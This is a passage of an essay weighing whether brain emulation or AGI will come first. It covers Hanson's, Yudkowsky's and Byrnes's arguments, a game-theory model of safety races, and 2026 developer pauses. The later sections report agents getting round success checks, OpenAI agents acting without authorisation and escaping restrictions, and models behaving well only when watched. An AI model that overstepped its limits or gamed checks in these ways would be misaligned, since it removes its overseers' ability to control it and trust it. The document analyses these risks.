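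- Premise 3: Designing AGI needs insights into intelligence that nobody has, and at past rates of progress these will take several centuries.
- Conclusion: Emulation will probably come before AGI.

Hanson argued in 1994 that a good enough model of the brain's small parts ought to exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brains keep working through small disturbances. He conceded that the model might be hard to find.

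The "several centuries" come from an informal poll. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson recalls asking AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He had a different reason for expecting, in 1994, that hardware would match the brain well before programs did. He argued that software keeps improving long after the hardware for it exists, and that programmers can do much more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first buyers could.

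The argument is attractive partly because it seems to let us forecast progress instead of guessing when someone will have a brilliant idea. Anyone can follow the price of computing, and the falling cost of mapping each neuron gives a fair idea of how scanning is going. But nobody can say what fraction of the work on cell models is done, because the rules of learning are still unknown, so emulation also depends on solving an unpredictable scientific problem.

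In his 1994 remark about porting software without understanding it, Hanson also said that one must understand the language it was written in. Someone writing an emulator for a games console can often consult the processor's manual, and even without one, she faces a small set of instructions that engineers designed to be regular. The brain's "language" is the behaviour of living cells, which nobody designed or documented.

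### How Hanson's position has changed

In 1994, Hanson's scenario depended on AI being hard to build. His book about a society of emulations, *The Age of Em*, supposes that people will be able to make them cheaply "within perhaps a century". Defending the book on his blog, he went further and wrote that even if emulations took many centuries, they would still arrive before human-level AI built by the usual methods, including statistical ones.

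A few years later he raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide to the future from at least 5 per cent to 80 per cent. He did so because he now expected ordinary software to take over mental work gradually, one kind of task at a time, leaving plenty for emulations to do whenever they appeared. The book would be relevant if emulations earned 10 per cent of the world's income. This could happen even if engineered AI were already doing most of the work when the first emulation was created, so his higher estimate does not support the claim that emulation will come first.

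The new argument depends on AI progress coming in small steps. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson observed that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that citations to academic papers are not concentrated in a few big advances in any field. He also saw no sign that the AI boom of the time differed from earlier ones.

Hanson has kept to this view in the era of large language models, though with much less confidence about the order. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, a short magazine piece from when GPT-3 and DALL-E were making news, he put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150 and guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first. That is a much weaker claim than that emulation would win even if it took many centuries.

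He discounts new systems partly because of his own experience. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about some dramatic AI demonstrations, decided that human-level AI must be near, left for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. He now thinks that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people misjudge the remaining distance because their own minds feel simpler than they are. This is a good reason to distrust excitement, but it is an equally good reason to distrust his colleagues' answer of 5 to 10 per cent, which requires them to know the same distance.

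Hanson prefers to track how much the world pays for AI compared with human labour, a share he described as very low and rising very slowly. This share is a sensible measure of how much work AI does, but it gives poor early warning. Employers pay for an ability only after it exists and they have learned to use it, so a program that could do every office job would have earned nothing on the day its developers finished it.

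More recently, Hanson writes in the blog post *AI is Acceleration* that recent events have not taught people much more about the social impact of future AI, and he still mentions emulations beside AIs as populations that could grow very fast. In *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026), he was still lecturing on the scenario at an event in Puerto Rico, although his blog posts from the autumn of 2026 are mostly about culture and morality. He evidently hasn't abandoned emulation, but "a bit more likely" seems to be his latest comparison, and he made it before most of the progress described below.

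### Whether anyone has copied first and understood later

Yudkowsky answered Hanson on a mailing list for AGI researchers. He asked whether anyone in the history of technology had *first* produced a useful effect by imitating biology at a low level, without knowing the principles behind the effect. He wrote that one example would not surprise him, but that three examples or a single major one would.

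He could think of none. Cars do not reproduce the biochemistry of horses, sonar does not reproduce the biochemistry of bats, and people do not build dams the way beavers do. Yudkowsky drew two lessons from such cases. Engineers do eventually reproduce natural phenomena that once seemed mysterious. By then they understand the phenomena, so they can work backwards from the result they want and do not need to copy the original.

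This is a better argument than Tyler's remark about scanning birds, because it explains why copying tends to lose. It is also only about the order of events. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody in 1880 could have known when powered flight would arrive, but an observer could reasonably have guessed that some machine unlike a bird would fly before one with artificial tendons, muscles and flapping wings. He suspected that emulation appeals to people for the same reason a mechanical bird would have appealed to them in 1890. They can picture a future technology copying a brain cell by cell more easily than an insight that nobody has had yet.

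Some of the proposed counterexamples are irrelevant to his point because they involve using animals, not copying them. People sent messages by carrier pigeon for millennia before there were aeroplanes, and rode horses long before they drove cars.

When Horgan asked how engineers could emulate a brain that scientists can't explain, Hanson replied that explanation is a matter of degree, and that people already make working artificial replacements for organs they only partly understand. But engineers generally build these replacements from an understanding of what the organ is for. A cochlear implant, for instance, splits sound into frequency bands and stimulates a different part of the inner ear for each, because researchers had found that the ear sorts sounds by frequency. Its designers relied on that finding rather than a model of the ear's cells, so if anything, the implant belongs on Yudkowsky's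 list.

A better counterexample comes from genetics, where researchers have copied something without fully understanding it. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States assembled a copy of a bacterium's genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the control of the new genome. By 2016 they had made a version with only 473 genes, and they did not know what 149 of those genes did. However, they had a living cell to run the genome on, whereas people who want to emulate a brain must also build the machine that runs the emulation.

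The historical record Yudkowsky cites is also less decisive than it looks. Nobody in 1880 could have copied a bird cell by cell, so the method Hanson recommends was not available. That engineers managed without low-level copying when it was impossible is little evidence of what they would do once it became practical. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this is part of the pattern, because instruments fine enough to copy a living system also help scientists understand it, and understanding usually produces useful results sooner.

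Whether copying a mind is easier than designing one depends largely on whether intelligence comes down to a few principles or many separate tricks. Once engineers understood the few principles of lift, they could build aircraft without copying feathers. If intelligence also rests on a few principles, whoever finds them will have little use for a brain scan. If it is instead an accumulation of thousands of tricks that evolution found over hundreds of millions of years, a copy would save researchers from rediscovering them one at a time. Hanson leans towards the accumulation of tricks, which fits his belief that innovation comes in small pieces. The comparison with flight assumes that intelligence rests on a few principles, so it can't be evidence that it does.

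### Whether a brain can be simulated without understanding it

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, makes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he argues that nobody will get a working simulation of a brain without first finding out what its parts are for. He would like the porting argument to be true, because a file that reproduced a kind, clever adult and stopped working whenever anyone tampered with it would be about the safest advanced AI he can imagine.

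One of his examples concerns breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow. Researchers took decades to reproduce this behaviour from the properties of the individual neurons, even though it can be described in one sentence, the neurons are unusually easy to study, and everybody knew what the model was supposed to do. In the model that finally worked, in 2008, the cells released chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that in the standard account only receive signals.

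Another concerns food poisoning. Animals learn to avoid a taste if they feel sick a few hours after eating, but not if they feel sick within minutes or after several days. Researchers have traced this to two chemical changes in neurons. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and one wears off after three hours and the other after eight. A scientist who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds could measure these cells carefully and still be unable to make sense of her data.

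Byrnes uses such cases to question an assumption that makes porting attractive, that the brain has far fewer kinds of low-level component, such as types of neuron and synapse, than functional circuits. If that were true, simulating the brain by characterising its components would look like a shortcut compared with understanding it by working out its circuits. It is true of computers, which run an endless variety of programs on a few kinds of logic gate. Byrnes suspects that in the brain the two numbers are about equal. He thinks the number of circuits can't exceed the low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must also specify the rest of the body. The known number of component types keeps growing as biologists find stranger ones, such as a connection in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of the usual two, with one of the three sending its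 signal out through its dendrites.

His most persuasive point is that mistakes are harder to find in a simulation of a brain you don't understand. The first version of any brain simulation will be wrong. Modellers who know what a circuit does can see that it is failing to do it and look for the cause there. Otherwise, they know only that the model behaves oddly, and the fault could be in any of billions of places. The contract lawyer's family, for example, could tell at once that her emulation was not quite her, but not which receptor was causing the problem.

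Shiu's fly model gives Hanson some support because it predicted parts of a feeding reflex from little more than the wiring. But the researchers knew exactly what to look for. Byrnes himself does not consider the failure to emulate the worm conclusive, because David Dalrymple, who has worked on that problem, remains hopeful about a crash programme to upload humans.

If Byrnes is right that understanding must come first, anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could use that knowledge to build AGI with less work. An AGI needs only the brain's general method of learning, while an emulation also needs everything one particular person has learned with it. AGI developers could fill gaps in the science with artificial substitutes, but a substitute in an emulation might change the person. The natural way to run the brain's methods on a chip might also differ so much from the way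 neurons run them that developers would have to translate the person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses. Byrnes thinks that even if a finished human connectome were already in storage, emulations would probably precede brain-like AGI by a couple of years at most.

Byrnes's conclusion follows only if the understanding that emulation requires includes how the cortex learns. Knowing how the hypothalamus times the release of milk, for example, does not tell anybody how to build a machine that can do science. Emulation probably does require understanding how the cortex learns, because an emulation without long-term learning would be of little use. But even with a correct rule for how each synapse changes, a builder who started with an untrained network would also need to know how to arrange it and what to teach it.

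### Why a predictable route may still be slower

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then both at the Singularity Institute, compared the two routes in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Emulation reuses the software for intelligence that evolution has already produced, whereas designing AGI from scratch requires people to reinvent intelligence to varying degrees. Emulation would rely mostly on scaling up existing technologies such as microscopy and the simulation of brain tissue, so they thought it might be largely an engineering problem and therefore more predictable than other kinds of AI.

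They admitted that they knew little about de novo AGI. So many designs are possible that, in a comparison they borrowed, talking about "non-human intelligence" is like talking about "non-platypus animals". Nobody knew what groundwork a successful design would need, so nobody could say how long it would take.

The more predictable technology won't necessarily come first, and Muehlhauser and Salamon do not say it will. A bus due in an hour is more predictable than a taxi that might pass at any moment, but the taxi may well come sooner. One reader of their draft added that existing technologies only help to predict the latest date by which emulation should arrive. A clever shortcut could bring it much earlier, and shortcuts are as hard to foresee in neuroscience as in AI.

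The structure of the two problems also favours AGI. Emulation can't happen until computing, scanning and cell models are all ready, whereas AGI needs only one of many possible designs to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three technologies has an independent 50 per cent chance of being ready by 2060. The chance that all three are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. Now suppose that there are four independent approaches to AGI, each with a 20 per cent chance of success by then. The chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, which leaves a 59 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. In this example, AGI is more likely than emulation to be ready by 2060, even though each approach to it will probably fail.

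In reality, different approaches' chances of success are not independent. Cheaper computing helps everyone, and a single missing insight could block every approach to AGI, which is roughly what Hanson believes. But without a common obstacle like that, not knowing how to build AGI is a weak reason to expect it to come late.

### What large trained models changed

Both sides in the older debate mostly assumed that the builders of AGI would have to understand intelligence before they could design it. Hanson thought this would take them centuries, and Yudkowsky thought engineering always works this way. Large language models were not built like this. They are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the general layout of the network, the data and a training task, which at first is mainly predicting the next piece of a text. A program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers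 to improve the predictions, and further rounds of training reward the model for solving problems. The engineers never specify how to fix a bug or prove a theorem, and researchers can still explain only parts of how a finished model does these things.

A commenter on Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft also pointed out that people might create an "opaque" AI, one its makers do not understand, before they understood general intelligence. But few people treated this as the most likely outcome.

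Trained models most weaken the premise that AGI must wait for insights. Hanson expected the necessary computing power to exist before anyone had a program to use it. By djbinder's estimates that much computing power now exists, and developers have found that they can turn much of it into ability by training larger networks for longer, with modest improvements in method. Trained models also count against Yudkowsky's historical rule, because engineers have reproduced a good deal of human language and reasoning while both remain poorly understood. His prediction about which would come first still looks sound.

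These models are copies in one respect, because they learned from text that people wrote. Some advocates of a cheaper, "low-fidelity" kind of uploading argue that training on what a brain produces recovers part of the structure that produced it. But a model trained on the writing of millions of people doesn't reproduce any particular person, and it need not work the way their brains do.

The same technique could help emulation. If a neural network can learn to write without a theory of language, another might learn how a neuron behaves without a theory of the neuron, and modellers could skip much of the understanding that Byrnes thinks they need. But the learned part might match the real one for half a minute and then drift. It is easier to train a component to be useful than to be faithful to one person, so a project that filled enough gaps this way could produce a capable machine that was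 no longer a copy of anybody.

The progress of trained models can be measured partly by the length of the tasks they complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction in March had lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The tasks are mostly in software and related fields, where success is easy to score, and a 50 per cent success rate is well below what employers expect of a person.

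The research group Epoch AI combines scores from more than 40 tests into a single index. GPT-4 scored about 126, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch also found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, whereas Hanson's colleagues had reported no acceleration. But no point on the index marks human-level ability, so it can be used to measure how quickly AI is improving but not how far it is from that level.

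Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI still falls short of general intelligence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI #197*, his weekly review of AI news, that GPT 6.2 Astra, then the latest frontier model, was intelligent but in many ways less useful than earlier models.

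None of this proves that larger trained models will become AGI, but Hanson's argument now requires more than it did in 1994, when it was enough that nobody knew how to program a mind. For emulation to come first, trained models would have to stall well short of AGI, with no other approach replacing them during the decades that scanning and cell modelling may still need. Byrnes expects language models to stall, but he thinks AGI will then come from the brain's own methods of learning. Even in that case, emulation would come first only if Hanson is right that people can run a brain they do not understand.

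## How carelessness about goals changes the odds

Developers can now train capable models without understanding how they work, which makes it easier to imagine a group building AGI without knowing what goals it will pursue. The more time careful work would add, the more such carelessness lowers the chance that emulation comes first.

### The earlier of two dates

E, A and G are again the dates of the first emulation, the first arbitrary-goal AGI and the first goal-designed AGI. Emulation comes first only if E is earlier than both AGI dates, or E < min(A, G). Suppose that securing an AGI's goals takes d years of work beyond building it, and that careful and careless groups start at the same time and work equally fast. Then G = A + d, so emulation comes first only if E < A.

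In the earlier example, emulation arrives in 2060, careful AGI in 2070 and careless AGI in 2045, so d is 25 years. If even one developer skips the work on goals, emulation has to arrive before 2045, rather than before 2070, to come first.

Carelessness does not always change the order. If the extra work took only ten years, careful AGI would arrive in 2055, and emulation in 2060 would come after both careful and careless AGI. If emulation arrived in 2040, it would come before both. Carelessness keeps emulation from coming first only when E falls between A and G, and the chance of that depends on how far apart A and G are. People who think safe goals are a small addition to a working AGI should expect a narrow gap, while those who think safe goals are the hardest part should expect a wide one and have much more reason to worry about who is careless.

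Each additional careless team makes emulation less likely to come first, because only one team has to finish before it does. Suppose each careless team has an independent 20 per cent chance of building AGI before 2060. If emulation arrives in 2060, its chance of coming first is 80 per cent against one such team, about 33 per cent (0.8⁵) against five, and about 11 per cent against ten. Persuading nine of the ten to do the extra work, and so to finish after 2060, would raise the chance back to 80 per cent.

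Real teams are not independent, because they read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire one another's staff. Ten teams that all succeed or fail together are no more likely to finish than one. The effect of adding teams is therefore between zero and the figures above. More emulation projects would improve emulation's odds in the same way, but few people work in that field.

### Why haste spoils an AGI more than an emulation

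During the online argument of 2010, Shulman pointed out that AGI developers can gain more by cutting corners than emulation developers can. AGI designers can trade safety for speed at many stages. They can reward whatever result is easiest to measure, test only for the abilities they plan to sell, and release the system before anyone has examined how it reaches its decisions. The system may still do its job very well. An emulation is closer to all or nothing, because the process that copies the contract lawyer's skill also copies her scruples. If it works at all, its motives should be fairly close to human ones.

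The two routes also differ in when people can do the safety work. Making AGI safe requires control over its development, since some designs may be unsafe from the start. For emulation, much of the work could be done in advance by preparing laws and institutions. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, made the same point about arms races, which reward developers for abandoning safety. People know roughly what a human mind is like, so they can plan for emulations before the technology exists. She compared designing a powerful AI that would preserve what humans care about to threading a needle, because values differ starkly even between animal species and could differ far more between AIs.

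The obvious difficulty is that a damaged emulation could keep its skills but lose its conscience. Neurologists have described patients who kept normal scores on intelligence tests after injuries to the lower part of the frontal lobes, yet became reckless and indifferent to other people. A company in a hurry might find that its emulated lawyer drafted perfect contracts and start selling her services before her family had noticed anything wrong. Shulman accepted that developers would face some trade-offs of this kind, but thought them less severe than those in AI. That seems right, because developers can compare an emulation with the original person, whose conduct many people remember, while an AGI has no original. But a hurried developer may skip the comparison because it takes time.

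The contrast between emulations and careless AGI does not hold for partial emulations. Suppose the areas of cortex that people use for planning were enough for engineering work. A company could then save computing power by leaving out the structures behind fear, attachment and shame. There would be little reason to expect the resulting system to have human motives, so it belongs with careless AGI even though it came from a brain scan.

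A faithful copy might not be safe either. It would have the character of whoever volunteered, and Shulman himself expected competition among copies to favour some characters over others. One participant in *A world of competing human emulations*, an online discussion, argued that large differences in power have always tended to lead to abuse and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever. A rushed emulation is more predictable than a rushed AGI, but some of the predictable outcomes are unpleasant.

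### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. In its model, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

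Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

µ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point when teams' capabilities are spread over ten, so this will seldom change who wins. If µ is 0.1, even a small cut in safety outweighs any difference in skill.

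What the teams choose depends on what they know, and the paper considers three cases:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.
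- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team of capability c then chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the greatest risks, because they are unlikely to win without them.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The leader's safety now depends on its lead over the second team.

For two teams, the rule in the public case follows from the second team's payoffs. If the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it chooses s = min(1,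 Δ/e), which agrees with the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. To win, the second team would have to drop its safety to 0.05, and winning at that level is worth 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.25 × 0.2), so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the enmity is only 0.4 and the teams' ability to build AI is unchanged, the leader's safety doubles to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

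The paper also gives formulas for the overall chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. With µ set to 1, they produce these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

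More teams and more enmity increase the danger, as expected. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that discovers it is weak will gamble, and a leader that discovers a rival close behind has to cut corners. In the table, at an enmity of 0.5, private knowledge (each team knows only its own capability) is worse than public knowledge (every team knows everyone's). But for two teams with full enmity and µ at 2, public knowledge is worse, with a 42 per cent chance of disaster compared with 33 per cent for private knowledge.

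Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble with safety, and the most capable of many teams is seldom weak. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

Shulman's contrast implies that µ is higher for emulation than for AGI, since a team working on emulation gains less by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought that people could do little to change µ for any given technology, but that they might direct research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. Emulation would be a natural candidate, though they don't mention it.

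Unlike the careless developers discussed earlier, the teams in the paper know the exact risk of disaster and accept it only when they expect to benefit. A developer who sees no danger would set safety at 0 regardless of the enmity. A leader with a lead of 0.2 would then have to lower its safety to just under 0.2 to stay ahead. In the example with an enmity of 0.4, replacing a rival who knows the risk with one who sees none raises the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to about 80 per cent, even if the leader understands the danger perfectly.

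### An emulation project in the race

All the teams in the paper build the same sort of machine. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, one team instead builds AGI and its only rival builds emulations. The emulation team cannot go faster by skimping on safety, so its chance of a good outcome stays at 0.7. The other 0.3 is the chance of a bad outcome, from damaged copies or people who abuse their new power. The AGI team would finish ahead by 0.2 if it took no precautions, so it can raise its safety to just under 0.2 and still win.

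Winning is therefore worth about 0.2 to the AGI team, and letting emulation come first is worth 0.7 × (1 − e), where e is enmity. If enmity is 0.8, letting emulation come first is worth 0.14, so the AGI team races, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, it is worth 0.42, so the team lets emulation win, and the chance of a bad outcome falls to 30 per cent. An AGI team that saw no danger in its own work would race in both cases.

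Without the emulation project, the AGI team would have no rival and could take full precautions. So when enmity is high, an emulation project that is close behind but unable to win makes the outcome worse. This effect is smaller if other AGI teams are already in the race, because they apply the same pressure. The illustration also ends when the first project finishes, but if emulation came first, the world would still have to face AGI later.

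### Whether care slows developers down

The discussion so far has treated care purely as a disadvantage, but work on a system's goals can also make it more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained to follow instructions to answers from GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger but lacked that training. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, expected teams to have an incentive to be safe in at least some respects, because their systems must work in the real world.

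Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes competition can also reward responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices attract talented staff and rivals then copy the practices. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. He also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real".

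If Amodei is right, a wholly careless developer may not be the fastest. That would reduce the danger from the first AGI, but it would not make emulation more likely to come first, because developers who solve part of the goal problem because it helps sell their products would not be delayed and might reach AGI sooner.

Customers, however, pay only for care whose results they can see. A system that behaves well in ordinary use but badly when nobody can check it will sell as well as one that always behaves well, at least until something goes wrong. Guarding against this costs extra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's closer monitoring of its agents adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it needs to run them. That is a noticeable expense, but a much smaller burden than the 25 extra years in the example.

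Nobody knows whether 20 per cent is enough. Amodei writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers, even with AI helping them, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to give a superintelligent AI the right goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without really arguing for it. They disagree about d. If Amodei is right, careful AGI would follow soon after careless AGI, and emulation would have little time to arrive in between.

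Some people would hurry even after thinking hard about the danger. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Counting only the interests of particular people, who will die without medical advances, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully. Developers who followed this plan would take care only after AGI existed, so their caution would give emulation no extra time to arrive first.

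### Whether trained models have arbitrary goals

The models of 2026 first learn to predict text written by people, which is full of promises, apologies and arguments about what is fair. Developers then train them on examples of good conduct and reward answers that people approve of. This process is unlike picking a mind at random from all possible minds, which is what the word "arbitrary" suggests. A typical model can explain why betraying a client is wrong and will usually refuse to help with it. Few people in the 2000s expected an unfinished AGI project to produce anything so familiar.

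In later training, though, developers reward models for completing long tasks, and often use a program to check whether they have succeeded. A model that passes the check gets the same reward whether it solved the problem or found a way round it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An agent can act this way without having strange or hostile aims. If it has learned to finish tasks but not to treat boundaries as part of them, it may cross a boundary simply because the boundary is in the way.

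"Arbitrary-goal AGI" is still the right term, because the same developers say they need better methods of alignment (making an AI's behaviour match human intentions). But the term does not mean that every goal is equally likely. A trained model that became AGI would probably start much closer to human values than the old arguments assumed, though it could still depart from them where training rewarded that.

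This reduces but does not remove emulation's advantage. A model can learn how people talk about their motives without having those motives, so it may behave decently in situations that people often write about and unpredictably elsewhere. An emulation should have the motives themselves, at least those of one person, although life inside a computer would be unfamiliar to her too. People who once preferred an emulated person to a random mind now have to compare her with a machine that was trained on a vast amount of human writing and usually behaves well. That comparison is closer, but it affects which technology would be better to have first, not which is likely to arrive first.

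### What AI developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy closely resembles the leader's rule in the race model, where a short lead means fewer precautions. The change is hard to call careless, because Anthropic had considered the danger and concluded that stopping alone would not help.

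In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic.

In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after a security incident involving its agents and signs that its next model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of development for safety reasons. Anthropic did not follow. It had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety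 standoff* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and governments on the pace of development, and talks with China. The four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Later that month OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after another agent got past its restrictions. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

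OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is probably the best evidence of restraint, because a company that gives up a finished product loses sales at once. But the restraint did not last long, and by December Mowshowitz was reviewing GPT 6.2 Astra.

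On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the second essay in which Amodei explains that the company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

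Sceptics doubt that this amounts to much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, and it released new models on 9 November. But the same article records that Anthropic made a larger sacrifice when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. If his account is accurate, Anthropic gave up much of its lead for safety, as a leader can in the race model.

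Meanwhile, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. A company that works twice as fast but loses six weeks in a year still does as much as it would have done in 92 weeks at the old pace. Smaller experiments also continued during the delay, so the loss was less than six weeks.

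None of this gives emulation much time. If developers lost six weeks in every year from 2026, the careless AGI in the example would arrive around the middle of 2047 instead of 2045, still more than twelve years before emulation. If only one company stops, the first AGI is delayed by no more than that company's lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So even if every American company stopped for good, the first AGI would probably arrive only about a year later, assuming Chinese developers kept going at the same speed.

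That is why both companies now want rules that cover everyone. Amodei wants US law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, and to let the government block training or release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own progress on that measure.

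In the race model, publishing such figures can be dangerous because it shows every team how close its rivals are. But rivals will struggle to agree on a limit that none of them can check, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. OpenAI complains that it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

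So far there is no such law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the only result in Washington was a voluntary agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. He may be right that small companies could not afford it. But in the race model, fewer teams usually means less danger, so losing those companies might make the race somewhat safer, even if it harmed competition.

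Even Amodei's full programme would slow AGI by months at a time, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants American developers to pause as soon as possible and the United States to negotiate a long slowdown with China. Such an agreement might delay careless AGI long enough to affect whether emulation comes first. But if the negotiations failed, he too would want American developers to resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China.

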